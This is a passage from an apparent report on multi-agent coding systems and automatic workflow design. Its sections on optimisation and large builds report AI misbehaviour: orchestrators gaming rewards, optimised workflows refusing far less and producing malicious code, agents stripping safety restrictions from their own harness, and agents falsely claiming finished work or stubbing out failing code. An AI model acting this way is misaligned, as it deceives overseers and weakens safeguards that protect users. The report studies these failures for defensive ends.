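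ChatDev's ablation has a related problem. When Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from the prompts, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. When they stopped before the testing phase, in which agents run the program, the share fell only to 81%. But deleting the descriptions did not change the number of agents, so the larger drop shows the value of instructions such as "careful reviewer for bug detection", which a developer could also give to one agent. One of the deleted instructions was to prefer graphical interfaces. Without it, the programmer agent wrote command-line programs, the kind that the user in the to-do example requested.

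The HumanEval results let us roughly separate the effect of running the code from the effect of the company procedure. Executable feedback added 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, so MetaGPT without it scored about 81.7% on HumanEval. Hong and colleagues advertised a 28.2% relative gain over GPT-4, using the 67% that OpenAI had published. In their own runs, plain GPT-4 scored 72.4%, and 81.2% once a short script extracted the code from its replies. The rest of MetaGPT's procedure added only half a point to that 81.2%, which is less than one of the benchmark's 164 problems, so nearly all of MetaGPT's lead over a single GPT-4 call with code extraction came from running the code.

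Later work on short problems supports this. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) tested a coder with different combinations of an analyst that plans, a tester that only reads the code, and a debugger that runs it. Teams with a tester, or with an analyst but no debugger, wrote code that was 50% to 130% more complex than the other teams' code and no more accurate. In an earlier comparison of 19 models, Ashrafi found that extra planning and reviewing roles generally lowered accuracy, while adding a debugger was worthwhile.

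A ten-line function needs little product management, though, and dividing the work has had better results on larger jobs. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) translates whole code repositories from one programming language to another. Its test results fell by 22.7% without the agent that analyses the code first, and by 30.3% without the agent that runs the tests. In *AgentModernize* (2026), which rewrites old business software, splitting the work raised the average score from 12.4% with a single prompt to 23.8%. Adding feedback from a validating agent left the average almost unchanged at 23.0%, because it improved some of the eight test cases and made others worse. One case fell from 75.8% to 12.1% as corrections introduced new errors.

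### Errors that the procedure stops and errors that it passes on

A fixed procedure is most effective at reducing omissions. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) compared a plain prompt with teams of agents that followed the waterfall model, the traditional sequence of requirements, design, coding and testing. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, most versions of the procedure reduced cases of missing code from 50 to one or two. Two other models, which had left out less to begin with, also improved. However, errors in checking the user's input rose sharply.

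Required headings have a similar limit. They ensure that the Product Manager writes some requirements, but not that those requirements match what the user meant. In the to-do example, the Product Manager wrote "a due-date filter" in the PRD as "list the tasks due on a given date". The Architect named a function after that reading, the Engineer implemented it correctly, and the QA Engineer wrote a test that passes only if an unpaid rent task due yesterday is left off today's list. If the user wanted to see overdue tasks, the PRD is wrong and every later document repeats the mistake. Running the code can't reveal it, because the tests are based on the same PRD.

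In an example in the appendix to Hong and colleagues, the user asks for a program to draw images, but the PRD printed below the request describes a tool that reads the colour of pixels on the screen. The Architect's design matches the PRD, and its section for anything unclear reads "The requirement is clear to me." The mismatch between request and PRD is probably an editing slip that mixed two projects, since the finished program shown at the end is a drawing app. Even so, an agent that reads only the PRD could not notice such a mistake.

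Information can also get lost between a correct plan and the code. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) found that MetaGPT's plans were so abstract that the coding agent had trouble following them, and that adding a step to interpret the plan helped considerably. Similar mistakes are common in other systems. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), agents left out the feature entirely in 32.4% of the unmet requirements and built only part of it in another 21.7%. Coding errors accounted for 34.1%.

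The simplest remedy is for the user to read the PRD before the Architect does. It is short and in plain English, and correcting one line at that point takes far less work than correcting five documents later. MetaGPT's 2023 version made this harder than it should have been. Hong and colleagues write in their ethics statement that people can start, observe and stop a run, but they list as a limitation that users have difficulty interrupting individual agents or choosing where an agent should start. MIT's AI Agent Index lists no monitoring or shutdown procedures for MetaGPT, and no safety evaluations by its developers.

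## Programs that design the team

In AutoGen and MetaGPT, a person designs the team by writing the rules of conversation or the company procedure. Later systems give some or all of that job to a program. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues sketched a first step, in which MetaGPT's agents rewrite part of their own instructions between projects. Each agent summarises the feedback from past projects, and the system keeps the summaries in long-term memory. Before the next project, the agent uses them to update its constraint prompt, the part of its role description that limits how it works. If a user had complained that the to-do list hid overdue tasks, the Product Manager might add "state whether date filters include overdue items".

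Only these constraints change. The roles, their order and the required documents stay as a person wrote them, so anyone who reads the code still knows which agent checks what. But the procedure doesn't test an edit before the agent adopts it, so a wrong lesson from one project carries over into the next.

### How AFlow searches for a workflow

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, let a program change the structure of the team as well, and they test every change. In AFlow a workflow is a set of nodes connected by Python code, which can include loops and conditions. Each node is one model call with four settings: the model, the prompt, the output format and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Given a task T and a scoring function G, the goal is to find

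W* = argmax G(W, T)

over all possible workflows W. To keep the search manageable, the researchers fix everything in a node except its prompt. They also supply ready-made building blocks called operators, such as Test, Review and Revise, and Ensemble, which combines several attempts at an answer.

AFlow needs many tasks that a program can score, so it can't optimise for a single request like the to-do list. A developer would have to collect a set of small apps with tests, run the search on those, and use the winning workflow for later requests.

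AFlow searches with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of options and returns more often to the ones that have scored well. Each node in the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is an edit that turns one workflow into another.

```
best = blank template (one node, no prompt)
repeat up to 20 times:
    parent = pick from the top workflows and the blank template
    child  = optimiser model makes one edit to parent
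    score  = average of 5 runs of child on the validation tasks
    record the edit and its effect in parent's history
    if score beats the best so far: best = child
    stop early if the top scores no longer improve
return best
```

Before the loop starts, AFlow sets aside 20% of the tasks for validation, runs the blank template on them five times, and keeps the tasks whose scores vary most. It then picks each parent at random, with probability

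P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))

where n is the number of candidates, s_i is the score of candidate i, s_max is the highest score, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. The first term gives every candidate some chance, and the second favours high scores. With three candidates that scored 90, 85 and 80 percent, the probabilities would be about 76%, 16% and 8%. Keeping the blank template among the candidates lets the search start afresh if it gets stuck.

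The optimiser is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments. It receives the parent workflow, earlier edits to that workflow and their effects, and logs comparing the workflow's answers with the correct ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it added operators in rounds 2 and 3 and made useful changes to prompts in rounds 8 and 10. In round 5 it added a node that reviewed finished answers and changed them without further reasoning. Accuracy fell, and the best workflow was not built from that version.

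### What the search gained and cost

Zhang and colleagues compared AFlow with hand-designed methods and with an earlier automatic method, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS). All the workflows ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini. Self-consistency, the best hand-designed method on average, generates five answers and selects the one with the most agreement.

| Test set | One model call | Self-consistency | ADAS | AFlow |
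| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (code) | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

AFlow beats self-consistency by 4.3 percentage points on average. On HumanEval, the difference is about four of the 131 test problems. The larger gain on MBPP is ambiguous in the same way as MetaGPT's results, because AFlow found workflows there that write and run tests, while none of the hand-designed methods in the table runs code. The search found this useful step without a person suggesting it, but a developer who already knows to run the code might gain much less from the search.

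Zhang and colleagues also report that AFlow let smaller models beat GPT-4o on some tasks at 4.55% of its cost. That figure covers running the finished workflow, not searching for it. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) estimates that one 20-round AFlow search costs about $44, which matters less the more requests the workflow handles. Switching models may require a new search. The HumanEval workflow that AFlow found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8% when GPT-4o-mini ran it, less than self-consistency.

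ADAS works in much the same way but keeps a simpler record. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), a "meta agent" reads an archive of all earlier designs, describes a new one and writes it as code. It then reviews the design twice for novelty, tests it on validation data, and tries up to five times to repair the code if it fails. Zhang and colleagues attribute ADAS's poor scores to the archive, a plain list that gives the model little guidance about which edit to which design helped. However, they ran the comparison themselves, and ADAS averaged below a single model call, which suggests that its set-up may have been unfavourable. *HierFlow* (2026) still uses tree search, applying a light version to each subtask separately.

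Since late May 2026, Claude Code has offered what Anthropic calls dynamic workflows, which don't use a search like AFlow's. Claude writes a JavaScript program that directs many subagents on the task at hand. Anthropic describes the program as "a script you can read and rerun", and Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) presents it as custom-built for each task. Unlike the workflow AFlow selects, which has outperformed other candidates on a set of test problems, a workflow written for one task may not be tested before it is used on that task.

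### Orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely, can also train an orchestrator to assemble a team during the run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found only one company that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. According to the survey, Moonshot's disclosures are too incomplete for others to reproduce the training.

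In the "agent swarm" of *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, the orchestrator has tools for creating subagents and assigning them work. Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model, because a correct final answer doesn't show that every worker did well, and a wrong one doesn't show that they all failed. The reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

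The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, since otherwise it tends to do everything itself. The orchestrator can hack this reward by starting many subagents without dividing the work usefully, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so only r_perf remains.

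Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, measured in critical steps. The count for each stage of the run is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start two subagents on the to-do list, and they need five and eight steps. The stage counts as nine critical steps, although the agents took 14 steps in all. A third subagent that writes documentation in six steps at the same time adds nothing to the count. A reviewer that also needs six steps adds seven, because it has to wait for the finished code and so needs a separate stage.

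The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, against 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. But a single agent with a method for managing its context reached 74.9%, so most of the gap may come from the single agent's cluttered context rather than from its working alone. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% against 72.7% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On Moonshot's own benchmark, with tasks designed to reward parallel work, the swarm scored 58.3% against 41.6% for the plain single agent. These tests cover searching, downloading, reading and long-form writing, but not programming or safety. The comparison with a single agent also doesn't show how well an untrained orchestrator would have done with the same subagents. The next version, K2.6, has a higher limit of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, according to Kimi's *Agent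 Swarm Capabilities*.

Two research systems penalize the workers' resource use more directly. *E³-Orch* (2026) rewards task performance and well-formed plans and subtracts the cost of execution. In *COLLATOR* (2026), a bonus shrinks as the workers use more tokens, with tokens from stronger models counting for more. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) points out that a single reward for a whole run can't show which decision made it fail. COLLATOR addresses this problem by changing one field in the team's specification, such as the strength of the model given to one worker, then running the original and changed versions and comparing their rewards.

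### How a safety check can disappear

That comparison is a sensible way to cut waste, but it can also make the team less safe. Suppose one worker reviews code for commands that delete files. If a weaker reviewer leads to the same scores on the training tasks, the comparison favours the weaker one because it costs less. The reward is accurate for those tasks, but it doesn't measure the rare task where the stronger reviewer would have caught a destructive command.

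If a check matters on a share p of tasks, the chance that it matters on none of n validation tasks is (1 − p)^n. AFlow's split of HumanEval leaves 33 validation problems, so a check that matters on one task in 200 would have about an 85% chance of mattering on none of them. More validation tasks help only if the score also drops when omitting the check causes harm. A test of whether the to-do filter returns the right tasks will pass even if the program has overwritten the user's old tasks.txt.

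AFlow's stated objective contains no cost term, so it doesn't directly reward removing a check that does no harm to the score. But AFlow starts from a blank template and replaces its best workflow only when the score improves, so adding only a check that leaves the score unchanged would not produce a new best workflow. A human approval step would fare worse, because no one is present to answer during an automatic evaluation. A workflow that stops to ask before overwriting a file would probably never finish and would score zero.

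A person could catch such omissions by reading the workflow, since AFlow returns readable code. But its algorithm doesn't include this review, and the search runs every candidate several times before it selects one. That is harmless for school mathematics. If the agents have access to a shell, however, the search runs up to 20 unread programs, and the developer needs to isolate them from anything valuable during the search as well as afterwards.

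### Safety before and after optimisation

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how AFlow affected safety. They ran it for 20 rounds on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, starting from a workflow with a single step that generated an answer. They then gave the first and final workflows requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. The share of requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share that produced working harmful code by the benchmark's standard rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

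The final workflow looked harmless. It made three independent attempts and used an ensemble node to choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this node tended to pick the more detailed answer even when it was more harmful. In one case, it rejected code that only printed messages in favor of code that communicated with an attacker's server.

The extra attempts may also partly explain why the workflow refused so rarely. If each of the three attempts had an independent 36.3% chance of refusing, and the ensemble always chose an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did. That would happen 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the 5.6% observed. Attempts by one model at the same request are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, and AFlow may also have changed the prompts. Instructing the ensemble node to consider safety helped only a little,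 raising refusals to 13.1% and lowering attack success to 77.5%.

This is a large drop in safety, but it comes from one optimised workflow on one model that is now well out of date. The failure also differs from the one above, because the starting workflow had no safety check to remove and the damage came from a step that the search added. No published experiment seems to have started with a workflow that contains a safety check and counted how often optimisation removes it. This would be easy to test. Researchers could put a critic in front of the code executor, repeat the search many times with and without a token penalty, and count how many of the winning workflows keep the critic.

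*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) studied a case closer to ordinary programming. It optimised a coding agent's harness (its prompts, tools, control loop and checks) and tested whether the agent's code resisted known attacks. When an earlier optimisation method rewarded only working code, security rose by 3.3 and 3.6 percentage points on the two sets of tasks used for tuning, but fell by 3.4 and 7.1 points on unfamiliar tasks. Each set had 28 to 30 tasks, so these changes amount to one or two tasks and are weak evidence of harm. They do suggest that optimising for working code won't reliably improve security.

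In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had modified themselves failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for unmodified agents. The self-modified agents also completed more tasks in all but one of the combinations tested. The benchmark is designed to find situations in which pressure to satisfy users leads to unsafe behaviour, so neither rate is typical of normal use.

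### Safeguards for automatic design

The obvious remedy is to include safety in the score. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests making each new version pass safety tests before it can produce the next. Yu and colleagues had their own search treat function and security as separate goals. Security rose by 36.6 and 21.4 points on the tuning tasks, but by only about half as much, 20.0 and 10.7 points, on unfamiliar ones. *MaMa* (2026) replaces fixed tests with an adversary that attacks each proposed team by taking over agents. The resulting designs were significantly safer than those of other methods in all its test environments.

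Some safeguards should not be open to optimisation. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent able to edit its own harness may remove the safety restrictions in it. The researchers kept their protections, including isolated sandboxes and a scan for reward hacking, in parts the agent couldn't change, and they recommend reviewing the evolved code before use. For the to-do list, the operating system would block writes to tasks.txt regardless of the workflow's code.

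Software can do part of the review. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) introduces APSIS, a tool that translates a workflow into a common format and looks for known patterns of faulty logic without running the workflow. It found 36 previously unknown bugs in real workflows, and its developers knew of no earlier tool that checked a workflow's logic before execution. This analysis suits AFlow's Python and could in principle suit Claude's scripts. There is much less to analyze in a system like Kimi's, because the orchestrator chooses the team during the run and no complete workflow exists beforehand.

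## A lead agent and its workers: the coding systems of 2026

Like Kimi's orchestrator, the coding tools of 2026 commonly choose their team during the run. The user talks to one agent, the lead, which reads the code, divides the request into tasks, starts other agents as workers and gives each a written brief. Each worker starts with a fresh context and returns a result. The lead then merges the results and has them tested. In Projects, a feature of the coding tool Cursor, the lead writes no code. Cursor says this leaves the lead always free to respond to the user.

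### Magentic-One's ledgers

Microsoft researchers had built much of this design by 2024. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an orchestrator with four workers: one operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code, and one runs code without using a model. Agent Framework's magentic pattern is based on this system.

The orchestrator keeps two written records. The task ledger holds the facts it has, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, its educated guesses and a plan. For the to-do list, it might look like this (the example is invented):

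```
Given:      command-line program, filter by due date
Look up:    does the folder already hold a task file?
Work out:   the date format in that file
Guess:      the user also wants to see overdue tasks
Plan:       1. read the folder  2. write the code  3. run it
```

Here the guess about overdue tasks is labeled, so a person or another agent can see that nobody has confirmed it. MetaGPT's requirements document had no obvious place for such a guess.

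The progress ledger is shorter, and the orchestrator rewrites it at every step by answering five questions: whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent goes next, and what instruction that agent gets. If the team is looping or stuck, the orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the counter passes two, the orchestrator stops giving instructions, writes down what may have gone wrong, and revises the task ledger and the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start again from the new plan.

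Fourney and colleagues tested the ledgers on GAIA, a set of questions that require research with several tools. Replacing their orchestrator with a plain AutoGen group chat cut performance by 31%. But the replacement also lacked the planning, loop detection and explicit instructions to workers, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. With the models of late 2024, the full system answered 38% of the GAIA test questions correctly, compared with 92% for people.

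When the researchers removed workers, some teams found other ways to do the missing workers' jobs. Without the agents that write and run code, the file reader read a program and predicted its output. A team may therefore still be able to do a job after one of its workers loses a tool.

Later systems kept the ledgers but changed who controls them. *Magentic-UI* (2025) requires the user to approve any new plan. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, stores each task's number, description, owner and status outside any agent's conversation, partly so that agents can't use vague prose to claim progress they haven't made.

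### Task lists, locks and working copies

Magentic-One's orchestrator calls on one worker at a time, while coding tools run several at once. Much of the coding tools' extra machinery keeps these workers from interfering with each other.

Claude Code's agent teams share a task list, which Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes. A task is pending, in progress or completed, and no agent can claim it until any tasks it depends on are complete. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished one can pick up the next available task itself. Claude Code locks a file during the claim, so two teammates can't take the same task at the same time.

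This lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task but not from editing the same file, so Anthropic advises giving each teammate different files. Task status also depends on agents updating it. Teammates sometimes finish a task without marking it complete, which blocks every task that depends on it, and the lead sometimes treats the team's work as finished when it isn't. A developer can attach a small program, called a hook, that runs when an agent tries to mark a task complete and can refuse the change. If the hook ran the tests, marking a task complete would depend on their results as well as the agent's judgment.

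Teammates send each other messages through mailboxes, which are files on the user's computer. Each message goes to one named recipient, so an agent has to send a copy to each teammate to reach them all.

A more thorough way to prevent overwriting is to give every worker its own copy of the code. Developers usually do this with worktrees, a feature of git, the standard program for recording versions of code. Each worktree is an extra folder attached to the same project, where an agent can edit files without changing anyone else's. OpenAI's *Codex app features* recommends worktrees for running independent tasks side by side. *CAID* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a study that compared worktrees with softer isolation, in which agents were not physically separated. Worktrees raised the score from 55.5% to 63.3% on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, and from 56.1% to 59.1% on Commit0-Lite,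 where they write software libraries.

Separate copies of the code postpone conflicts until somebody merges the work. Git then reports a conflict if two workers changed the same lines. It cannot detect that one worker's function returns text while another's expects a date, so the merged program needs its own tests even if every worker's part passed separately.

An agent team in Claude Code can have a teammate write a plan and send it to the lead for approval before it edits anything. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, so this step is not a real check. The usual permission rules for edits and commands still apply.

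### Subagents, teammates and threads

The tools differ mainly in which agents can message each other. A subagent normally reports only to the agent that started it. In Codex, the main thread waits for all the results it requested and combines them into one answer. This suits jobs where only the result matters, such as finding every place in the code that reads a date. In Claude Code, subagents that Claude has named can also message each other.

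In an agent team, any teammate can write to any other, and the user can write to all of them. Anthropic recommends agent teams for work that benefits from argument. In one of its examples, five teammates investigate different explanations for a bug and try to disprove each other's. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates. Only the lead can add teammates. Once a user has switched the feature on, any subagent that Claude names starts as a teammate, and Claude Code doesn't ask for confirmation, so a user can end up with a team without having requested one.

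Codex threads are more loosely organized. A thread is a full conversation that the user can open, continue or archive, and it can work in the project folder, in a worktree or in the cloud. Threads can start and message other threads, so a user can build a hierarchy from them but has to write its rules. Groth wrote his rules as a reusable set of instructions, in which each project has one orchestrator that doesn't build anything and creates a visible thread for each piece of work.

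He later moved the system to Claude Code, whose separate sessions gained a similar ability in August 2026. MacRumors' *Claude Code Adds Cross-Session Messaging on macOS* (2026) reported that only text passes between sessions, not the conversation history, files or permissions. Anthropic says the receiving session can hold a message until the user approves it, or refuse it.

Groth's orchestrator now hands each bug or feature to an "owner" with its own worktree, and a fresh agent reviews the result. A higher-level orchestrator passes work to the other orchestrators and follows up on stalled tasks. One of his apps went from 82 commits in a week in late September, with Codex, to 1,516 in the week of 5 October, with Claude. Groth attributes the increase to the newer model. But he used to work for a day or more before committing, so some of the increase may come from smaller commits, and the count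 doesn't show whether the app got better.

### The to-do list with a lead and three workers

Suppose the user adds two sentences to the usual request: "Show overdue tasks under today. My old tasks are in tasks.txt, so leave that file alone." The lead settles the data format itself and writes this task list:

```
1  define Task(title, due, done)   lead        completed
2  store.py: load and save         worker A    in progress   needs 1
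3  filter.py: due_on(tasks, day)   worker B    in progress   needs 1
4  main.py: commands               unclaimed   pending       needs 2, 3
5  test the whole program          unclaimed   pending       needs 4
```

Workers A and B can start at once, each in its own worktree. Whoever finishes first can take task 4 when both parts are ready, and a third worker does the testing. B's brief might read:

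```
Write due_on(tasks, day) in filter.py. Each task has a title,
a due date (possibly missing) and a done flag. Return the tasks
due on that day. Edit no other file. Report anything unclear.
```

The brief is clear but leaves out the overdue tasks. Suppose the lead did pass on the warning about tasks.txt, but only to A, because A writes the storage code.

| Agent | What it has | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
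| Lead | The user's messages and the workers' reports | Whatever the workers tried or assumed and didn't report |
| A, storage | Its brief and the warning about tasks.txt | The overdue rule, and how B compares dates |
| B, filter | Its brief | The overdue rule and the warning |
| Tester | Its brief and the merged code | Any requirement that the lead left out of the brief |

A's code loads due dates as text, while B's filter compares them with date objects, so the filter finds nothing. Because the workers edited different files, git merges their changes without a conflict. The tester catches the bug the first time it runs the program. Teammates might have caught it earlier if A had messaged B about the format. Subagents that report only to the lead would have depended on the lead to notice it.

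The missing overdue tasks are harder to catch. Even if A and B can talk freely, neither can warn the other about a rule that neither has read. The tester will find the fault only if the lead included the rule in the tester's brief. The user can reduce this risk by putting lasting requirements in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that every Claude Code teammate loads when it starts.

The worktrees only partly protect tasks.txt. A git worktree contains only files that git tracks, so if the user never committed tasks.txt, the workers' copies don't include it and their tests can't damage it. The merged program could still damage it when the user runs the program in the original folder, which does contain the file.

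### Three large runs

Builders have published detailed accounts of much larger jobs. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports a February 2026 experiment at Anthropic to write a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor's agents built a web browser, a project that Fortune (2026) covered in January. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) recounts how he had Claude translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

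| | C compiler | Web browser | Bun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents at once | 16 | Hundreds | About 64 at peak |
| Duration | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not published | About $165,000 |
| Code | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 535,496 lines translated |
| Who divided the work | The agents themselves | Planner agents | Scripts, under one engineer |
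| Main human part | Tests and special roles | Instructions and system design | Translation rules, monitoring, merge |

Only the browser run had a lead agent in this section's sense. The other two show that many agents can work on one program at the same time, but they provide little evidence on whether a lead is the best way to organise them.

### How the agents were organised, and what failed first

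Carlini used no orchestrator. Each agent ran in an endless loop in its own isolated copy of the code. It claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result and deleted the file. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the later one to choose another. Some agents had standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

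This worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because every agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved the problem with a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. A failure then pointed to the remainder, so different agents could work on different bugs. Late in the project, new features also kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic tests that blocked such changes. Most of Carlini's own effort went into tests and feedback of this kind, so the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate.

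Cursor tried locks too, but they failed. In its first system, agents of equal rank shared one file that recorded who was doing what. Agents held the file's lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Agents also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Carlini's locks may have worked better because each covered a single task, so an unreleased lock blocked only that task. But he also used a different model, and nobody has tested the two schemes side by side.

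In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the designs that followed. A design with a planner, an executor, workers and a judge solved many of the coordination problems, but the whole team had to wait for its slowest worker. Merging the planner into the executor gave one agent too much to do, and it began to stop at random, do the work itself and claim to have finished when it hadn't. An "integrator" that checked every change became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers.

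In the final version, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It can hand parts of its job to sub-planners, which can do the same. Each worker takes a single task, uses its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. It returns one handoff note describing what it did, any departures from the plan and its concerns. In the to-do list example, worker B could write in its note that it wasn't sure about overdue tasks.

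At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits an hour. Cursor got this speed partly by accepting errors. When it required every commit to be correct, a single typo could stall the system while many agents tried to fix it. Lin now expects the agents to repair a small, steady number of mistakes as they go, and suggests a final clean-up before release. He says the week-long run needed no intervention once it had started. But people had rewritten the instructions between runs, after an early version of the browser had a structure that couldn't be extended into a full browser.

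Sumner used about 50 dynamic workflows in Claude Code, in which a script fixes the order of work. He spent three hours writing translation rules with Claude and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

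The full run went wrong in about two minutes. All the agents shared one folder, and some ran git commands that set aside or erased the others' uncommitted work. Bun was too big to give every agent its own copy, so Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four worktrees, with 16 in each. Later, while trying to get the code to compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He stopped this by having the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Tests that used up memory and disk space crashed the machine several times. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output and had Claude change the scripts when he saw a recurring mistake.

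### What the successes can prove

These accounts show that such projects can succeed, though the three products are not equally finished. The Bun port is the most convincing example because it passed Bun's entire existing test suite before Sumner merged it and, according to Bun, Claude Code has used it since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that Claude Code was using the port by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his installed copy. The team has since found and fixed 19 errors that the port introduced, so the test suite missed some errors despite having over a million checks.

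The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, but for one of them it uses GCC for a small part of the job. The code it produces is slower than the code GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the source and, as Willison reports, compared it to a competent textbook implementation. Cursor did not intend its browser for outside use, and Lin expected it to have flaws.

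These reports don't show how often such runs fail. Three successes could come from four attempts or from four hundred, and companies have little reason to publish failed runs. Carlini is a partial exception, because he had given earlier Claude models the same task. Most could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any real large project. To get a better estimate, someone would have to name a set of projects in advance, run them all and publish every result. All three builders also work for companies that sell these tools, which is a reason to trust their lists of failures more than their estimates of the labour saved, such as Sumner's guess that the port would have taken three engineers a year. None of them gave a single agent the same job and budget, so the reports can't show how much the team contributed.

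The jobs were also unusually easy to check. Carlini had compiler test suites and GCC to compare against, and Sumner had the old Bun and its tests. Cursor's agents had published web standards, but Lin found that agents told to implement them went deep into rarely used features. The to-do list has no existing program to copy and no test suite, only the user's three sentences. Someone has to turn those into tests before a large team can work unattended.

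## When a team does better than one agent

The compiler, the browser and the Bun port had no single-agent run for comparison. Researchers have compared teams with single agents on much smaller jobs, and the single agent has usually done better on coding tasks. The dispute over teams intensified in June 2025, when two companies that build agents gave opposite advice.

### Cognition's argument against teams

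Cognition makes a coding agent called Devin. Its co-founder Walden Yan wrote a post titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents* and explained the reasoning in an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). His example is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One worker builds the background and another draws the bird. Each knows only what the main agent told it, so they may both follow their instructions and still produce parts that don't fit together, such as scenery that looks like a Mario game and a bird from a different game.

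Yan recommends giving every worker the main agent's whole history, including the files it read and the answers it got, but doesn't think this is enough when workers run in parallel. Almost every action involves a choice that nobody wrote down, such as a naming style or a date format, and a worker can't see the choices others are making at the same time. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* quotes Cognition's summary: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." In the to-do example, the worker that loaded dates as text and the worker that compared date objects had each made a reasonable choice.

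Even two excellent programmers would have this problem if they couldn't talk to each other, because the information they lack doesn't exist yet when the lead writes the briefs. A better lead could anticipate more of the decisions, but hardly all of them.

Yan preferred to have agents work one after another, each with the full history of the earlier work. This is slower than working in parallel, and the history eventually outgrows the context window, so Cognition trained a separate model to select what to keep. Yan made an exception for subagents that only read code, and he expected agents to be able to work as a team once models got better at tracking what information other agents have.

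Ten months later he had partly changed his mind. In April 2026 Cognition announced that "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents can analyze the code but only one changes it. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists the patterns: a coding agent paired with a separate reviewer, a small fast model that consults a larger one on hard questions, and agents that delegate tasks down a hierarchy. Devin can also hand parts of a large task to other Devins working in parallel on separate virtual machines, which seems to go somewhat beyond the single-writer rule.

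### Anthropic's argument for them

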